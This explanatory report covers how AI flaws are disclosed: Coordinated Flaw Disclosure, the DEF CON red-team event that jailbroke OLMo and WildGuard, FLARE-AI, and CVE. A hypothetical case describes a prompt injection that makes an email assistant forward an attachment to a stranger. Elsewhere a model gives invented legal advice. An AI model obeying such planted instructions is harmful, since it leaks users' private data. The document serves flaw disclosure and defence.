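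The calculation also assumes that every attempt is the same. Attackers learn from their failures and change their wording, so they may succeed more often than calculated. A vendor that sees one prompt fail 300 times learns only about that prompt. OpenAI could have tested its first filter for ChatGPT 300 times with the published prompt and still missed the variation that Dropbox's researchers found a few weeks later.

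## What reporting systems have been proposed for AI flaws?

A chatbot that gives false legal advice can cause someone to lose a court case without leaking data or damaging any system, so the problem wouldn't qualify for a CVE identifier. Since 2024, overlapping groups of researchers have been designing ways to report such problems along with security weaknesses. Under one proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, people judge a model against its vendor's own description of it. A later project, FLARE-AI, offers a web form that prepares one report for several organisations. People have tried both on a small scale, but there is no evidence yet that either gets models repaired faster.

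### Judging a model by its own documentation

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This covers bias and failure to perform the intended task as well as security weaknesses. The definition works only if the vendor has documented the model's intent and scope.

The vendor therefore starts the process by publishing a model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. The card states the system's intent, or what it is for, with measurements where possible. It also states the scope, including known weaknesses the vendor can't or won't fix in the next year. The card should describe the whole system, because a filter may block hate speech that the model would produce on its own.

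In the process Cattell and colleagues propose, someone who finds a flaw sends the vendor sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the model card. The vendor first checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent. It can accept the report, reject it or ask for more data. After a rejection, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may examine the vendor's confidential data but not share it. Cattell and colleagues want this panel because the vendor may be the only party able to check a claim about its own model, and so shouldn't make the final decision.

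One proposed system would add recognised flaws to a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. It would also keep the samples that show each flaw and rerun them periodically, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next.

Every model makes some mistakes, so a few bad outputs may not prove a flaw. Suppose a vendor states that its malware detector misses one malicious file in ten, an error rate that Cattell and colleagues use in one of their examples. A reporter submits 50 malicious files, 12 of which the detector missed. If the files are a fair sample, a detector with the stated error rate would miss 12 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so the report is strong evidence of a flaw. But the same detector would be expected to miss 12 files out of 120, and a reporter who tested that many could submit those 12 with only 38 of the files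 it caught. The vendor may therefore reject a report on statistical grounds, and the adjudicators may ask for the vendor's own data before deciding.

The weak point is that the vendor writes the standard. In an example scope statement from Cattell and colleagues, a vendor lists small alterations to images as a known weakness of its classifier and tells customers not to use it for sensitive work. That statement would put much research on adversarial examples out of scope, although customers would at least have a written warning. A vendor could also promise very little. Cattell and colleagues found the model card for one base model from the French company Mistral too sparse for their process, though they accepted that Mistral meant other developers to build on the model.

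The proposal includes a "common use" clause, which makes flaws in a particular use of a model reportable once enough people use it that way, even if the vendor never mentioned that use. The proposal doesn't specify how many people are enough, and often only the vendor will know how many customers use a model in a given way. An adjudicator might need the power to demand those figures, but the proposal doesn't legally require vendors to supply them.

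Cattell and colleagues expect vendors to take part out of self-interest, since it is better to hear about a flaw before someone exploits it. This argument is persuasive when a flaw could expose customers' data, but less so when accepting a report would mean publicly admitting that the product doesn't do what the company advertised.

### Two days at DEF CON

The proposal had its first trial in August 2024 at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open-weight language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and answers. Participants wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A successful report had to show that the flaw was important, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the model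 card.

Most reports failed the first check. Many participants had obtained a single forbidden answer and treated it like a software vulnerability, where one working example is usually enough, but the judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. The $50 awards attracted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying for single-prompt ones at the end of the first day. The total paid included a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, so at most 12 of the 200 reports could have earned $500.

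The bonus went to a security engineer whose early reports were all single prompts. He was frustrated when the judges rejected them, but after several conversations he produced systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early awards. They also concede that the event would have failed if the judges hadn't been able to talk to participants in person, which a company receiving reports through a website would find hard to copy.

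A policy researcher found a different kind of flaw. OLMo's model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and the model gave it readily, sometimes with invented details. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That may be true of developers who read the card before building a product, but someone who asks the finished chatbot about a tenancy dispute may never see the card. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a vendor can therefore resolve a flaw by changing the model's description without changing the model.

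Participants were partly testing an accident of the setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer outright. This made bypasses easier, and the participants didn't know about it. Similarly, outsiders who test a commercial chatbot can rarely tell whether a failure comes from the model, the filter or the way the company connected them.

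Judging harm was also difficult. Some answers were dangerous only if the user had bad intentions, and some were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. The judges could consult legal experts at the event. McGregor and colleagues advise vendors to consider prohibiting a use, such as medicine, if they lack the expertise to assess reports about it.

The event didn't test the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues had planned. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, while volunteers helped participants argue their cases. Nobody therefore knows how well an appeal to an independent panel would work, although it is the reporter's main protection against a vendor that rejects valid reports. The later FLARE-AI paper describes an independent panel at the event, which conflicts with McGregor and colleagues' first-hand account.

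### One flaw, many companies

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure handles one vendor at a time, but an attack on one language model often works on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and safe harbours for people who test the companies' models.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise a plan for flaw reports that they developed with co-authors. A report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name any policy it violates, and carry tags to help recipients decide what to fix first. They also recommend measuring how often bad outputs appear in response to relevant prompts, so that a vendor can distinguish a rare mistake from a failure that happens half the time.

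Reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to everyone able to help, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) illustrate how recipients could subscribe to tags. Meta might ask for every report about Llama 3.3, and a government agency for every report about cybersecurity. Majumdar and Pendleton belonged to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which runs a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

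A centre holding reports of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for criminals, and publishing the reports could give them a list of attacks to try. Longpre and Appel propose delaying publication. The centre would set a period for each sensitive flaw and consider requests to extend it. Coordinators already handle software flaws this way, and it should work for a hosted chatbot that one company can update. With an open-weight model, a repair may never reach the old copies, and the summary gives no rule for how long the centre should wait in that case.

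### An invented report in FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, provides the standard form and some of the routing, but not the centre. The form has eight steps and six required fields, with up to 30 fields for people who want to give more detail. It uses early answers to decide which later questions to show (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*).

Suppose a researcher is testing PostPal, an imaginary email assistant that a small firm built on a larger company's model. Using her own accounts, she finds that PostPal is vulnerable to prompt injection. When a message it is summarising contains an instruction to forward an attachment to a stranger, it sometimes does so.

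The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answered no to the first, because she used test accounts, yes to the second, and no to the third. If she had answered yes to the third, the form would have stopped and directed her to the proper authorities, since possessing the evidence can be a crime. Her answers make this a vulnerability report, so the form will include questions about attackers.

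She can leave out her contact details, but then the vendor can't ask her questions. She gives PostPal's name and version, the underlying model, and how she accessed that model. Developers need these details because people can use the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

Next she chooses a type of harm, in this case a loss of privacy. She rates its severity as high for an individual and lower for society. The two ratings are separate because a problem that seems minor in one conversation, such as flattery, can matter a great deal across millions of them.

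In the description, she writes that the attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts and that PostPal forwarded nothing in 40 attempts with ordinary messages. The success rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The form doesn't require these statistics, but without them PostPal's maker might test the attack twice, see it fail both times and close the report. At a 30% success rate, two tests would both fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49).

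She then adds steps for reproducing the attack, describes each file she attaches, and explains what access an attacker would need. The form lists the policies that apply to the systems she has named, so she can mark any the behaviour may violate. She also records that the flaw isn't public and that she plans to publish in 90 days. Companies and coordinators had told the FLARE-AI team that this information was critical for setting priorities, but of the 12 existing systems the team examined, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's collected it.

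Finally, she downloads the report in a machine-readable format and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on her answers, in this case probably the model's developer and the CERT Coordination Center. PostPal's maker may be too small to be on the list, so she might have to send them the file herself.

### What the form can't do for the reporter

In practice, she might have to send most of the copies herself. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in the launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that the demonstration delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. The download may still save time, as Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

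Automatic routing also depends on the reporter knowing which systems are affected. For example, Longpre and colleagues' sample report describes the attack that recovered a layer of parameters from commercial language models, but it names only OpenAI's system as affected and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as the places to disclose it. Google's interface had the same weakness, but a report sent only to those places might never have reached Google.

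The sample also marks the attack as high severity and as having already caused real-world harm, but the researchers who found it had OpenAI's permission to run it and saw no immediate practical danger. Two people could therefore reasonably classify the same flaw differently, and the answer about harm affects the form's other questions and its suggestions for where to send the report.

A coordinator can correct some of these mistakes. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform for handling vulnerability reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the centre's staff and a specialist AI security team will review reports submitted through FLARE-AI, look for other products with the same weakness and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with all affected companies. This comes closest to the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel wanted, at least for security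 flaws.

Tests of FLARE-AI have so far focused mainly on usability. Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers in the group used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. Their complaints led to clearer wording, an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model, and a space to describe each attached file. Longpre and colleagues leave future research to measure whether the system increases reporting or helps companies respond faster.

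Making reports easier to send could also overwhelm the people who receive them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, raised this concern in Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026). The fabricated SQLite advisories of July 2026 show how much work one account can create for others. FLARE-AI's planned routing could send one false report to a dozen companies at once.

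McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system that gives less attention to people with a record of bad reports. But FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports and, by default, doesn't store them, which would make it hard to build such a record or recognise duplicates. Anonymity does protect people who fear retaliation, and criminals can't steal reports that aren't stored. Without such records, recipients have to check the reports themselves. A large company can automate some of this, but a small developer may have to read every report.

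### Where people can report flaws now

Longpre and colleagues compared FLARE-AI with 12 other systems, whose forms they viewed between July 2025 and January 2026. Four of the forms belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and cover only those companies' products. The table shows the main channels that accept reports about any company's systems.

| Channel | Run by | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Route to publication |
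|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | AI incidents, mainly deliberate attacks | 15 | 53 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities, including in AI | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
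| CISA incident form | US government | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| 0DIN | Mozilla | AI flaws, with bounties | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Academic and industry researchers | Any AI flaw or incident | 6 | 17–30 | No |

Only three of the 12 existing systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some arrangement for sharing reports with other organisations. FLARE-AI collects 22 kinds of information, more than any of the others, but its designers chose the categories for the comparison. A reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers 21. FLARE-AI's main advantage is that it can prepare one report for many recipients.

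The comparison covers how the forms are designed, not how many reports arrive, so it can't show which channels people use. The AI Incident Database has the clearest record of activity, and its numbering had reached at least incident 680 by August 2024. But it gathers most of its material from news stories, so the number reflects how often journalists write about AI failures more than how often researchers report flaws. Cattell and colleagues point out that neither this database nor the AI Vulnerability Database coordinates disclosure or gives vendors a way to reply.

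In July 2026, the FLARE-AI team still listed these registries and MITRE as partners or intended recipients. The CERT Coordination Center had already connected its own system. The center is probably the best choice for someone who has found a security weakness in several companies' products and wants help contacting them. The two databases seem better suited to flaws that are already public, or that an embargo would not help anyone fix.

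Governments have mostly offered guidance and ways to share information. In January 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an AI playbook that encouraged companies to voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities. Later that year, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute advised developers on how they could adapt disclosure programmes to handle bypasses of AI safeguards, but this work did not create a new place to send reports.

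CISA's role had become less clear by late 2026. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect software vulnerabilities from government and industry and coordinate repairs. CISA takes part, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration hadn't announced, and may not have decided, who would run it or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

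By November the White House also had an AI task force that did not include CISA. Experts warned that this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* by Geller (2026). A researcher can still report a prompt injection through CISA's channels, but has little reason to expect them to handle reports of a chatbot giving biased or dangerous answers.

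### Extending CVE instead

One objection to all these channels is that the world already has a vulnerability list, CVE, which security teams and their scanners rely on. A new list would have to attract those users from scratch. CVE began in 1999, and the catalogues and scores that make it useful took several more years to develop.

The case for a new system also rests partly on an undercount. Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE identifiers for machine learning, and Longpre and colleagues repeated that figure in 2026. By November of that year, 29 CVE records cited the weakness type for prompt injection alone. The existing system was therefore handling more weaknesses in AI products than either group acknowledged, though most were in the software around a model.

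The proposals still keep a role for CVE. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell describes his scheme as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. FLARE-AI's reports include the details that a CVE record needs, so a researcher can fill in the form without first choosing between the two systems. The CERT Coordination Center can assign a CVE identifier to a flaw that qualifies.

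Extending CVE seems better for security weaknesses, since a second identifier for the same prompt injection would only confuse the people trying to fix it. The case for extending CVE is much weaker for bias, false medical advice or a bypass that breaches nobody's security. To include these, CVE would have to change its definition of a vulnerability, and its staff, who already struggle with ordinary software bugs, would have to judge questions of law, medicine and culture. A separate list could also record how often a flaw appears.

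A separate list is still useful only if companies pay attention to it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when their competitors' systems may have the same flaw. In June 2026, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill that would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group, who advised on the bill, told Knight that the database would give developers a reason to fix their systems and let users compare the safety of different systems.

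Public comparison could embarrass a company into acting, but it could also make the most tested model look the worst. The database would therefore need to record how thoroughly people had tested each system as well as how many flaws they found. It would also need staff, and NIST could not keep up with the vulnerability database it already had.
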